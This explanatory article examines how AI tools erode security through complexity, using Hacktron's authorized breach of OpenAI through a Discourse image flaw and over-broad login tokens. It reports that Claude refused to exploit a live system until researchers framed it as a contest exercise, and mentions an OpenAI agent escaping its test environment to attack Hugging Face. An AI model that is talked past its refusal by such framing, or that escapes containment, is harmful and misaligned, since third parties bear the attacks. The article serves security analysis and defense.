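# Hacktron's OpenAI breach and the limits of security through complexity

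## The argument and the terms it depends on

Security through complexity means relying on a computer system to be so complicated that working out how to attack it isn't worth the effort. Large organizations run thousands of connected programs, many written by outsiders, and the work of finding a way through them has long deterred attackers. In an October 2026 discussion in Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, Dhiraj Sasidharan and Prashant Nair argued that AI tools are eroding this protection by combining several weaknesses into one route of attack. Their example was a breach of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, by researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security startup.

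Nair is group chief information security officer of Airtel Africa, a telecommunications company. Sasidharan has long done similar work in the Gulf. CM-Alliance's *INSIGHTS WITH CYBER LEADERS* (2018) introduced him as a former director of IT security at Dubai Holdings, and a Gulf News photo caption from one of its cybersecurity forums lists him as head of security assurance at a financial institution. The discussion is very probably the column "How AI is exposing the limits of security through complexity", which Gulf News grouped with Pereira's *Who signs off when AI acts for you?*, a 19 October report on the risks of AI agents.

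In July 2026, three Hacktron researchers, helped by Anthropic's AI model Claude, broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They did this by combining a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum with a mistake in OpenAI's login system. Through one of those accounts they reached OpenAI's internal code repository. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) there to prove their access without learning anything sensitive.

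### The vocabulary of a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do, like a ground-floor office window whose latch doesn't fully close. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, like a bent wire that lifts the latch. Developing a working exploit can take more skill than finding the vulnerability. Hacktron's researchers knew of the forum flaw before they had a working exploit for it.

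Chaining means combining several vulnerabilities so that each gives the access needed to use the next. Suppose the window opens onto a mailroom, and somebody has left the key to the records office on a hook there. The mailroom holds nothing else worth stealing, and the key is harmless as long as no stranger gets in. An inspector who looked at each fault separately might put both near the bottom of the repair list, even though together they let a burglar reach the records.

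Web browsers show the same pattern. A browser isolates each web page from the rest of the computer, so a single flaw in its page-handling code rarely gives an attacker the whole machine. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, chained three flaws in Google Chrome to let an attacker run code on a Windows computer. The work took six days and used a publicly available OpenAI model. Google has since fixed all three flaws.

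Single sign-on (SSO) lets a user reach several services with one login. After the login, the user's browser presents an access token, a piece of data that proves the user has logged in, instead of sending the password again. The token is like a festival wristband, because bar staff will serve anyone who wears one without asking for a ticket. Anyone who copies a token can therefore act as its owner until the token expires or the service cancels it.

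The damage a copied token can do depends on its scope, meaning which services accept it and what actions it permits there. Similarly, a festival wristband may admit its wearer to the campsite but not backstage. Some of the tokens Hacktron obtained from OpenAI's forum belonged to employees and also worked far beyond the forum.

A bug bounty is a program that authorizes outsiders to look for vulnerabilities and pays for those they report. Hacktron's test was authorized under OpenAI's program. OpenAI paid the team $6,500, according to 吕 (2026) in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (roughly, "Three people and one Claude break into OpenAI's internal code repository"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI has since raised its rewards, as Hale (2026) reported in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

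A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organization's security, and has to explain security failures to the board. Nair is a CISO, and the argument about complexity is largely about what CISOs can still rely on.

### Complexity and obscurity

Security through complexity is easy to confuse with security through obscurity, which means relying on an attacker not knowing how a system is built. Hiding a spare key under a flowerpot is an example, and it stops working for good once somebody finds out where the key is. Cryptographers have warned against relying on obscurity since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

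Complexity can protect a system that has no secrets. A country's tax code is public, yet companies pay specialists a great deal to find loopholes in it. Similarly, anyone can read the source code of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (Breck-McKye, 2026) recounts how, on 21 October 2026, the security firm Wiz published PHP2Shell, an exploit that could run an attacker's code on any PHP website, and gave AI tools much of the credit. Secrecy cannot have protected those websites until then. Either the code was too intricate for anyone to work out the exploit, or nobody had looked hard enough in the right place, and the difference matters little to an attacker with limited time.

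The OpenAI breach is a less pure example of security through complexity. The diagram that rootxharsh and colleagues published of their route has eight links. The first four are open-source components whose code anyone can read, so complexity hid that half of the route. The second half, which depended on OpenAI's login arrangements, was at least partly obscure. No public document listed which services would accept a forum user's token, and 吕 writes that the researchers were surprised to find that some tokens worked elsewhere. A patient person trying tokens on different services might have found this half without much analysis.

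The standard advice is that complexity weakens security, and hardly any organization would write "our systems are too complicated to attack" into a policy. Dor (2024), chief technology officer of the security company Check Point, wrote for the World Economic Forum that complexity reduces visibility and makes organizations more vulnerable to human error and attacks. Dor recommends consolidating security tools into a single platform. Check Point sells such a platform, but people with nothing to sell often make the same diagnosis. In Gulf News' *CXOs warn of an ‘AI Vulnerability Storm’*, an earlier article in the same series, one contributor argued that experts have far more trouble finding weaknesses in systems that are unclear or poorly documented.

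Companies come to depend on complexity without deciding to, by putting off work. A company leaves an old forum server unpatched because it doesn't seem to lead anywhere important. It leaves a login token valid for too many services because finding out which ones need it would take a week. Each decision is reasonable if no outsider ever works out how to connect the server to the token. Nobody records that assumption, so a CISO may not know how many of the company's defenses depend on it.

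AI agents add to the complexity. Salah Suleiman of the security company TrendAI told Pereira that every agent a company deploys becomes "a new identity, entry point, and target". In the same article, Daniel Churches of DXC Technology cited his company's finding that only 47 percent of organizations have fully integrated governance for such agents. Both men work for firms that sell help with this problem. Even so, an organization that adds agents faster than it tracks what they can access is adding routes that its staff have not mapped.

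### The reasoning step by step

The argument has four steps when laid out as premises and a conclusion. The wording is a reconstruction, not a quotation from Sasidharan or Nair.

1. Complexity raised the cost of finding a route into a system, because an attacker had to understand many parts and the connections between them.
2. Finding such routes needed experts, and experts were scarce, so few attackers could afford the search and they could afford it for few targets.
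3. AI now does much of that work cheaply.
4. Therefore complexity protects a system less than it used to.

The account of how complexity slowed attackers is plausible, but it leaves out a drawback that Dor's point raises. Every added component can introduce flaws of its own, so complexity creates routes of attack as well as hiding them. When finding these routes took a lot of effort, the benefit of hiding them could outweigh the harm from the extra flaws. If finding them becomes easy, the extra flaws are no longer hidden. The conclusion may therefore understate the problem for some systems, where complexity would no longer give even weak protection and would make them less secure.

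The claim about scarce experts fits 吕's report that AI can now do a considerable share of the work of analyzing a vulnerability, writing the exploit and exploring the path beyond it, all of which may once have required senior researchers. Hacktron was a team of three with their own subscriptions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They were not amateurs, though, and the version of Claude they started with was open only to security researchers whom Anthropic considered qualified. The breach is therefore good evidence that AI makes a small expert team faster, but much weaker evidence that it lets novices do without expertise. This difference matters a lot to a company deciding how worried to be, because there are many more novices than experts.

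Among these examples, the XBOW case is the strongest support for the claim that finding exploits now takes little time and effort, because it gives a length of time and an outcome that Google took seriously enough to fix. Breck-McKye, a software engineer who uses AI heavily at work, likewise writes that hackers and researchers can find complicated exploits in a matter of hours. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". Much of this testimony comes from companies with a commercial interest. XBOW and Hacktron sell security services, and OpenAI makes its statement while arguing that defenders should get advanced AI soon. Their interest is a reason to ask how many attempts failed for each success they publicize, but it doesn't invalidate the successes.

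The argument concludes only that complexity protects organizations less than it used to, not that it protects nothing or that organizations have become less secure overall. OpenAI points out that the capabilities that help attackers also help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. A company that searches its own systems first and fixes what it finds could end up safer than before, even though its complexity protects it less. The claim that organizations are in more danger also depends on attackers making better use of these tools than defenders do.

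It is also unclear whether the example fits. OpenAI's login system accepted certain tokens too widely, which could be described as an ordinary configuration mistake that would have been dangerous in any decade. The breach illustrates an eroding defense only if complexity had kept people from exploiting the flaws earlier. That seems likely for the flaw in the forum software, which took real effort to exploit even with AI, but it is less clear for the token mistake.

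### Others who read the case this way

吕 made nearly the same argument before Sasidharan and Nair did. On 18 September, the day after news of the breach broke, 吕 wrote that defenses built on the complexity of systems and the scarcity of expertise were coming under new pressure. 吕 also cautioned that people led the operation, with authorization, and that Claude supplied key technical help. 吕 contrasted the breach with an earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

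TechFinitive's *The AI reality check* draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident. It argues that attackers rarely compromise one system in isolation, and that AI can quickly understand and exploit the relationships between systems. Those relationships are what make a large network complex. An AI agent carried out the Hugging Face attack, rather than a human team with an AI assistant, so the incident gives the argument some support that does not depend on Hacktron's skill.

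Other commentators drew slightly different conclusions from the OpenAI breach. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, said it exposed how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier, which is a claim about how many people can attack. Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, treated it as a case study in the pace of AI progress, because the researchers struggled with one version of Claude and succeeded with the next. Either claim could be true even if complexity still protects some systems quite well. Yicai, Bradbury and Collins were all writing about the same disclosure within a few days of each other, so their agreement doesn't count as three pieces of evidence.

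Breck-McKye takes a broader view and puts less of the blame on AI, which he considers both a cause and a symptom. Alongside the PHP exploit, he discusses a two-day Microsoft outage in November 2026 that probably began with a network configuration failure and had no known attacker. He also cites Axel Rischin, a former Microsoft engineer who describes layers of automated quick fixes on top of unresolved faults in the company's Azure cloud service. If Breck-McKye is right, some systems had become too complex for their own engineers to repair quickly, and organizations would have reason to simplify them even if AI had not helped attackers.

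## How the researchers got from a forum to OpenAI's code

Harsh Jaiswal, whose online handle is rootxharsh, led the work at Hacktron, with Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. Their write-up is the fullest account of the route and the only first-hand one. OpenAI and Discourse, which makes the forum software, have each confirmed the flaw on their own side, but most of the detail about how the team got from one flaw to the other comes only from Hacktron.

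The forum is a public message board where OpenAI's customers ask for help, and it holds little worth stealing. But visitors log in with a "Sign in with OpenAI" button, which sends them to the company's central login service. rootxharsh and colleagues write that after studying OpenAI's services, they had reason to believe that controlling the forum could give them a way through this login into the rest of the company. They were looking for such a connection, so the surprise that 吕 reports was probably about how much access the tokens gave.

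To test the idea, the researchers needed control of the forum's server. Like any member of the public, they could at first only open a forum account and post pictures.

### From a picture to the forum's server

The researchers had examined Discourse's own code before and thought it a difficult target. This time they looked at its dependencies, the components that Discourse's developers take from other projects instead of writing themselves.

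On 23 July the researchers began tracing what happens to a picture after someone uploads it to Discourse. Discourse normally checks pictures with a tool called FastImage, which can't read HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos. Discourse therefore passed HEIF files to ImageMagick, a decades-old conversion program, which used a library called libheif to decode them, so libheif was processing files that came directly from strangers.

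The copy of libheif on the forum's server had a buffer overflow, a common type of flaw. A program that decodes a picture first sets aside memory for the result. Certain malformed pictures made libheif write past the end of that memory, over data that other parts of the program needed. Often this just crashes the program, but a skilled attacker can sometimes control what is written where, and so make the server run the attacker's commands. The researchers needed Claude most for this step.

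libheif's developers had already corrected the faulty code about a year earlier. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts the delay down to Discourse, which hadn't taken up the correction. Hacktron's diagram places the gap one stage earlier, at Debian, the free operating system on which the forum software ran. Debian's maintainers try to keep each release stable for years. They generally hold on to the same version of a library and copy in only important corrections, above all security fixes, a practice known as backporting. To do this they need to know which changes are security fixes. The libheif developers had not documented this one as a security fix, so Debian's maintainers had no obvious reason to copy it, and Discourse built its forum on the package they supplied.

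How much blame the forum's operators deserve is debatable. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, calls the breach a supply-chain and identity failure that any competent security program should guard against. That seems fair for the login flaw but harsh for the libheif flaw. An administrator who installed every security update Debian released would still have had the faulty code. The corrected code was public the whole time, but finding it would have meant reading a year of ordinary changes to libheif, checking whether each one was an unannounced security fix, and doing the same for every other component. Hardly anyone has time for that, so the flaw stayed hidden because of the system's complexity.

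A cheaper defense was available. Trent recommends that companies run their picture decoders in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps a hijacked program away from the rest of the server. This gives some protection even against undiscovered flaws. Discourse added a sandbox for image processing after Hacktron's report.

Discourse published its advisory, GHSA-vhm9-85gw-x335, on 28 July. The flaw is also listed as CVE-2026-32882 in the international catalog of vulnerabilities. Discourse scored its severity at 8.8 out of 10, which counts as "high" on the usual scale, where "critical" starts at 9. The score covers what the flaw does to a Discourse server but doesn't cover what a particular customer has connected to that server, and for OpenAI that connection was most of the danger.

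People who run their own Discourse forum have to rebuild it to be safe. rootxharsh and colleagues warn that the update button in the web interface may not be enough, because it can update the forum software and leave the old copy of libheif in place. An administrator could see an up-to-date version number and still be exposed.

Many other programs use libheif. Hacktron's HEIF Heist project has since traced it to Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several popular tools for building websites. The evidence for these other cases is thinner. *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”* (roughly, "Fighting magic with magic: Claude 'hacked' OpenAI"), an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cautions that most of the published detail and the vendors' confirmations concern OpenAI.

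Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July, the researchers used the flaw on the live forum. They could then run commands on its server and had administrator rights over the forum.

### From the forum to ChatGPT accounts

Once the researchers controlled the server, they had login tokens belonging to people who had signed in to the forum, including some OpenAI employees. Normally this would have affected only the forum and its members.

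When a customer presses "Sign in with OpenAI", OpenAI's login service checks their identity and confirms it to the forum, which never sees the password. The forum needs very little beyond that confirmation, perhaps a name and an email address, but OpenAI's forum received much more. Trent, who explains the flaw most clearly, writes that a forum login could be converted into a working session in ChatGPT and Codex. The account's owner only needed to have signed in to the forum, and didn't have to click on anything.

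This flaw was in OpenAI's own login system and was unrelated to pictures or Discourse. Trent takes Hacktron to mean that an attacker could have got the same result through any other service on the same login path. If so, a ChatGPT account was only as safe as the least secure service where its owner had used that login, and OpenAI could have patched the forum perfectly and still been exposed through another service.

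The standard remedy is a correct token scope. Common login standards let the login service write the scope into the token, and any service outside that scope should then refuse it. If OpenAI had marked the forum's tokens as valid only for the forum, and ChatGPT and Codex had enforced the restriction, the stolen tokens alone would have been useless elsewhere, however good the exploit that obtained them. The researchers would still have controlled the forum, so they could have read members' private messages and posted announcements under an administrator's name. A criminal in the same position might have put up a fake login page and waited for an employee to type in a password, but that would have required the employee to make a mistake and taken time, during which somebody might have noticed.

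Trent describes "Sign in with OpenAI" on a forum as a convenience that becomes a way to take over accounts once an attacker controls the forum. The shared login spares employees who answer customers' questions another password, and security teams usually prefer one well-guarded login to many poorly guarded ones. But it can provide these benefits without the forum's tokens also working in ChatGPT.

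The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, about three hours after they broke into the forum. They sent the report through Bugcrowd, which handles submissions to OpenAI's bounty program. By then they had confirmed that the flaw led from the forum into other OpenAI products, but they had not yet accessed OpenAI's code.

### From one employee's account to the monorepo

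A ChatGPT account holds its owner's past conversations, which may be sensitive. Many accounts also have standing permission to act in other services. For example, a programmer can connect Codex to GitHub, where many companies store their code, so that Codex can read the code and propose changes. 李 lists Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the other services people connect. An intruder who takes over the account may be able to use all these connections without another password.

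The researchers compromised several employees' accounts, including one whose owner had connected Codex to OpenAI's organization on GitHub. Between 13:30 and 15:30 UTC on 25 July, they used that account to tell Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's monorepo, the single large repository that holds much of the company's code. 吕 writes that the stolen tokens gave access to OpenAI's GitHub service. They did so indirectly, by giving the researchers access to the employee's account, which was connected to GitHub.

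The pull request proposed a change to a README, a text file that introduces a project to newcomers. A pull request doesn't change the main code until somebody accepts it, and this one would have been harmless even then. It was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of how much work passes through the repository, because GitHub numbers such items in sequence within each repository. The researchers then added the new evidence to their report, contacted friends at OpenAI directly and stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC.

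Deutscher cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". 吕 cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems who say it does not contain model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model. A thief with only the code would learn a lot about how OpenAI builds its models, but would still need the data and computing power to train one.

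Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), they stopped without examining the source code. 吕 reports that OpenAI later reviewed its GitHub access and found limited reading of private code and of metadata (information about a repository, such as its file names and history), and some operations that changed code, but no wholesale copying. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) also mentions data about where OpenAI stores and manages its code.

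The two versions are compatible if Codex did the reading. An AI agent usually has to read part of a repository before it can propose a change, and GitHub would record this as activity by the employee's account whether or not a person saw the result. The change operations could have come from preparing the pull request. This is a guess, but it fits what both sides have reported. Hacktron would have been describing what its staff learned, while OpenAI described all the activity by the account.

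The researchers chose to limit what they read. 李, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the account could read private code and submit changes to it. A less scrupulous team could presumably have copied whatever Codex could open for that employee. It is less clear that it could have planted harmful code in a product, because companies normally have a second person review a change before accepting it.

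### Fixes, dates and disclosure

OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49 UTC on 25 July, roughly 14 hours after the first report. 吕 reports that the company narrowed the permissions of forum login tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. It needed to do both because narrowing the permissions on new tokens would not necessarily disable tokens somebody had already copied, and revoking old tokens would not have stopped another intruder from collecting new ones.

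Discourse had its own fix ready two days later. Until then, another attacker with a similar exploit could perhaps have taken over the forum, but could no longer have gotten from there into ChatGPT by the same route.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers start to review how the forum handles uploaded pictures |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 UTC | They take control of the forum's server |
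| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 UTC | They report the problem to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 UTC | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 UTC | OpenAI confirms its fix |
| 25 July | The researchers report the forum flaw to Discourse |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes its advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 and marks the report as resolved |
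| 13 September | Date on Hacktron's public write-up |
| 17 September | News of the breach breaks |

These dates follow Hacktron's timeline, the most detailed one, but other accounts disagree with it in several places. The Express Tribune dates the start of the operation to 23 July, while 吕 dates the discovery of the forum flaw to 25 July. Hacktron's timeline suggests how these dates arose, since the review began on 23 July and the break-in came on 25 July. 吕 also says Claude produced a working exploit the day after the discovery, but that can't be right, because OpenAI had already fixed its side by 26 July.

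Deutscher places the events in June and says the report reached OpenAI on 24 June. This looks like a slip, because the researchers needed a version of Claude that Anthropic released on 24 July. 吕 writes that Discourse fixed its flaw the day it heard about it, but according to Hacktron's timeline, Discourse replied on Sunday 26 July and finished the fix on Monday. 吕 may have confused Discourse's fix with OpenAI's.

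Sources disagree on when Hacktron disclosed the breach. CBS News reported that Hacktron published its blog post on Sunday, which would be 13 September, the date on the page. 吕 gives 17 September, and The Express Tribune credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting the incident first. Either the post went up on the 13th and hardly anybody noticed for four days, or Hacktron dated it some days before making it public. In both cases, OpenAI and Discourse had finished their fixes about seven weeks before the details came out.

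Hacktron's claim that everything took less than 72 hours holds up, since testing ended 63 and a half hours after 00:00 UTC on 23 July. But the count begins with the review of picture uploads. Hacktron had started studying leading AI companies a few months before the breach became public. The researchers also already knew Discourse and OpenAI's login arrangements fairly well, so a team starting from nothing would have needed longer.

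### What the bounty program covered

The testing was authorized in the sense that OpenAI accepted the report through its bounty program and paid for it. 吕 describes the entire process as authorized, and *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) also presents it as part of a bug-hunting program. However, in a comment that Hacktron published with its timeline, OpenAI said that it had "explicitly excluded" testing of the forum from the program, and that the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

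The first step, breaking into the forum, was outside the rules of OpenAI's bounty program. OpenAI probably excluded the forum because Discourse hosted it, and OpenAI could hardly invite strangers to attack another company's servers. Bounty programs often promise not to take legal action over tests that stay within their rules, but the researchers could not have counted on such a promise from OpenAI for this step. They reported the forum flaw to Discourse's own bounty program, on a platform called HackerOne.

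The login flaw was within the program, and OpenAI paid for it. It is less clear whether the last step, entering an employee's account and making a pull request, was also allowed. OpenAI's comment covers the forum and the login flaw but does not specifically mention the account or the pull request. Many programs ask researchers to stay out of other people's accounts and to stop as soon as they have proved their point. Hacktron had already reported the flaw when it entered the account, and could have left the rest for OpenAI to work out. The researchers continued in order to demonstrate the practical impact, and the pull request did show that a forum login could lead to the company's code. OpenAI accepted the updated report and thanked the team, so it seems not to have held the extra step against them.

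The exclusion would not have deterred a criminal, but a researcher who kept strictly to the rules would have had to leave the forum alone and might never have learned what its logins gave access to. Many large companies depend on systems that other firms run for them. If their bounty programs all exclude these systems, the connections between companies will get the least outside scrutiny, even though attackers who chain vulnerabilities look for exactly those connections.

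The size of the reward also drew criticism. Trent repeats Theo Jaffee's remark that a buyer who wanted the monorepo copied would have paid far more for the same route, and mentions two figures, 1,000 times the $6,500 bounty and $100 million. The first is only $6.5 million, and Trent doesn't insist on either. The bounty also covered only one of the two flaws. But Trent is probably right that the gap between the bounty and what a buyer would have paid was enormous, and that OpenAI was relying on the finders being honest.

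## What Claude did, what the researchers did, and what OpenAI's setup allowed

Hacktron's team wrote that "skilled human guidance remained important" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026) and never claimed that Claude broke into OpenAI alone. Cornelißen's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (roughly, "From the backport gap to the OpenAI account") compares Hacktron's write-up with the published security advisories and concludes that the strategy came from the researchers, while Claude shortened the time between an idea and a working exploit.

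| Task | Who did it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI, and the forum as the way in | People | The team expected the forum's login to lead further |
| Spotting the weak image path | People | They noticed that HEIF pictures took an unusual route through Discourse |
| Finding the flaw in libheif | Claude, at the researchers' request | Opus 4.8 found that the installed copy lacked some security fixes |
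| Writing the exploit | Mostly Claude | Opus 4.8 got partway and Opus 5 finished; people built the test setup |
| Adapting it to the forum's kind of server | Accounts differ | Cornelißen credits Opus 5, Trent the researchers |
| Noticing that forum logins worked elsewhere | People | No account reports whether Claude helped |
| Opening the pull request | Codex, on the researchers' instructions | It ran under the employee's account |
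| Deciding to stop | People | They also chose not to look through the code |

Claude joined partway through, after rootxharsh and colleagues had narrowed the search from the whole company to one library. They gave Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to check the installed libheif for security problems. That is a far smaller task than finding a way into OpenAI, and the case provides no evidence on whether Claude would have picked the same library unaided.

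Once Opus 5 had an exploit that worked on the researchers' own machines, they set it to work, without step-by-step guidance, on a forum of their own in Discourse's cloud. Claude at first declined to write an exploit for a live system that belonged to someone else. According to both Cornelißen and Trent, the researchers got past the refusal by making the target look like an exercise from a hacking contest. This can't have delayed them by more than a few hours, because Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July and the team controlled OpenAI's forum by 06:00 UTC the next morning.

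As Trent points out, the pull request in the final step came from the employee's session in Codex, OpenAI's own AI, and not from Claude. The Codex session needed no exploit to make it.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

The case allows a comparison between two models. On 24 July, Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with address space layout randomization (ASLR) switched off. This protection shuffles where a program keeps things in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who wants to overwrite a particular item must first work out where it is. A wrong guess usually just crashes the program. Discourse runs with ASLR on, so the first exploit proved that the flaw was dangerous but would not have worked reliably on the forum. Several more sessions with Opus 4.8 failed to make it work reliably with ASLR on.

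That evening the researchers gave the same problem to Opus 5 in a new session. About three hours later they had an exploit that worked on a Mac with ASLR on, and by morning they had a version for the kind of server Discourse uses. Collins wrote that the release of Opus 5 "changed everything".

Opus 5 may have succeeded because it was a better model. Refusals probably don't explain the earlier failures, since 吕 reports that the team was using a special version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security researchers, and Anthropic presumably made that version more willing to do such work. But we can't tell how much of the success came from the better model, because Opus 5 went second. By then the researchers knew which flaw to use, had half an exploit, and had watched several approaches fail. A new session doesn't carry over earlier conversations, but the researchers could still have passed on their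 work through the prompt or files. If they supplied the half-finished exploit, Opus 5 only had to complete it. Hacktron's phrase "the same problem" could describe the task with or without that exploit.

Luck may also have played a part, since the same model can succeed in one session and fail in the next. Suppose the two models were equally good and each session had a one in four chance of success. The chance of three failures followed by a success would be 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or about 11 percent, and any other fixed chance of success would make this pattern less likely. With five failures before the success, the highest possible figure falls to about 7 percent. So the result is some evidence that Opus 5 was better at this task, but weaker evidence than "changed everything" suggests, even before allowing for the head start.

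A fair test would give both models the same files and amount of time, and repeat the attempt many times with each. The researchers could also have tried Opus 4.8 again with everything they had learned. They had no reason to once they had a working exploit, and there is no account of them doing so.

An earlier Hacktron experiment suggests that Opus 4.8 might have completed the forum exploit with more time. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes how, in spring 2026, an older public version of Claude Opus helped a Hacktron researcher attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside Discord's desktop app. That took about a week, including roughly 20 hours of hands-on work by the researcher, whereas Opus 4.8 had about a day on the forum exploit. If another week would have been enough, Opus 5 saved the team some days, but they could have built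 the exploit without it. This is weak evidence because the two targets are different.

Hacktron's later work is better evidence that the forum exploit didn't depend on one lucky session. *HEIF Heist*, the page for its wider campaign against programs that decode such pictures, credits both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that getting from first probe to running code on a target's server took roughly one to three days. The page doesn't compare either model with Opus 4.8, however, and the team had more practice each time.

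### Time and money

The figure of under 72 hours is elapsed time. No one has reported how many hours the three researchers worked or how long Claude ran. An attacker planning a budget would want to know both, but a defender may care more about elapsed time because it limits how long there is to notice the attack.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes (unrelated to login tokens). Trent reports that Hacktron spent under $3,000 on tokens for the whole HEIF Heist campaign, which covered at least half a dozen targets, so the average was below $500 per target. Articles that give $3,000 as the price of breaking into OpenAI therefore overstate the token bill, but they understate the total cost, because the figure leaves out the researchers' pay and the months they had spent studying AI companies.

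A much lower figure, tens of dollars, has also circulated without a clear origin. For comparison, VPNCentral lists 1,765 requests to Claude, about 2.3 billion tokens and a cost of around $2,283 for the Chrome experiment, or about $1.29 a request. At that rate, $50 would buy fewer than 40 requests. That might cover one short session that went well, but it is unlikely to cover the failed sessions with Opus 4.8, the successful one with Opus 5 and the work of adapting the result to a different kind of server.

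The Chrome experiment cost nearly as much in tokens as the entire summer campaign. The campaign reused what the team had learned about one family of image decoders, so each new target should have been cheaper than the first. Newer models may well have been more efficient too, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the price fell steeply within a few months.

In both projects, the people were probably the larger expense. If the Chrome researcher's time was worth $150 an hour, 20 hours would have cost $3,000, more than the tokens. A three-person team working through a weekend on OpenAI would have cost even more. Claude helped the experts get more done in their time, but the tokens were only part of the total cost.

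The published accounts of how much time AI saved are informed impressions, and nobody has published a test in which people attempted the same exploit unaided. Trent writes that this kind of exploit used to need a specialist and weeks of calendar time. Cornelißen's summary says that Opus 5 built it in hours instead of days, which could be a comparison with human experts or with Opus 4.8. 李 describes the analysis and debugging that such exploits normally require but gives no duration. Even Trent's larger estimate covers only writing the exploit. It doesn't show that AI cut the whole breach from weeks to days, since Claude has no reported part in several of the steps.

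### How skilled the team was

All these figures describe what AI did for people who were already very good at hacking. Hacktron advertises a staff of experienced "red teamers", who attack companies at those companies' request, and top competitors in capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers race to break into practice systems. The team was also practiced at getting AI models to help. Hacktron's *here is how openai model hacked huggingface* cites the company's earlier work on Supabase, Palo Alto and PostHog as examples of AI models finding previously unknown flaws serious enough to compromise companies.

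The researchers showed some of that skill when things went wrong. When an exploit failed under ASLR, they recognized that it was worth more effort and kept working on the library. They also had a realistic copy of the forum's software, so they could quickly test each attempt. A novice with the same Claude subscription would have had to know that both the extra effort and the test copy mattered.

The wider campaign also took persistence. Hacktron warns that its exploits need adjusting for each target, and some attempts succeeded only after the team had uploaded thousands of pictures. Cornelißen reports that the models usually made the adjustments for a target in one or two days, without being told exactly which version of libheif it was running. So AI seems to have taken over much of the tedious work, directed by people who could tell when it was worth continuing.

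### What rests on Hacktron's word

Hacktron gains from a story in which AI makes hacking fast and cheap. CBS News describes the company as an AI security platform that tests software code. The HEIF Heist page invites companies responsible for important systems to book a call, and it lists Hacktron's own software, the Hacktron Harness, among the tools used in the research.

OpenAI and Discourse confirmed the flaws in their own systems, but they couldn't see what happened in Hacktron's sessions with Claude. The accounts of Opus 4.8's failures, the three hours with Opus 5 and the token bill all come from Hacktron, and Cornelißen's comparison with the advisories could not test them. Anthropic might be able to confirm some of this from its records, but 吕 reports that the company declined to comment.

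Hacktron published details that make its tools look less impressive, including the failed sessions and the thousands of uploads, which is a reason to trust its overall account. Its statement about skilled human guidance is weaker evidence of candor than it may seem, because the company sells expert services as well as software and benefits if customers believe they need both.

### Trent's objection

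Trent thinks the headlines gave Claude too much credit, because Claude helped with one step, and the unpatched picture decoder and OpenAI's login flaw mattered more. Trent also criticizes monitoring across the campaign. Hacktron says that, as far as it knows, only Shopify noticed anything, although the team's malformed pictures repeatedly crashed image-processing software.

The dates Cornelißen collected strengthen the complaint about patching. Although libheif's developers had not labeled their original correction as a security fix, the flaw appeared in the international catalog of vulnerabilities on 19 May 2026, with a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The danger was therefore public knowledge more than two months before the breach. Debian did not correct its package until 8 August, two weeks after the breach, when it also fixed eleven other libheif flaws. A careful person with the catalog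 and a list of installed software could have found the same flaw that Opus 4.8 found.

The usual checks could easily have missed the flaw in libheif, though. Cornelißen notes that none of the files where Discourse lists its dependencies mention libheif, so a team that scanned only those files would have found nothing wrong. A team that also checked the operating system's packages would still have had to act before Debian released a fixed version.

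The main reply to Trent is that lapses of this kind are very common. Hacktron reports that it could run its own code at Slack and Meta through the same family of decoders, as well as on GitHub Enterprise. In Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, an attacker could run code without logging in. Vercel, which makes Next.js, published a fix on 25 August. These organizations are well funded and have large security teams. If most of them had the same weakness, poor patching alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's code became reachable in July 2026 and not a year earlier.

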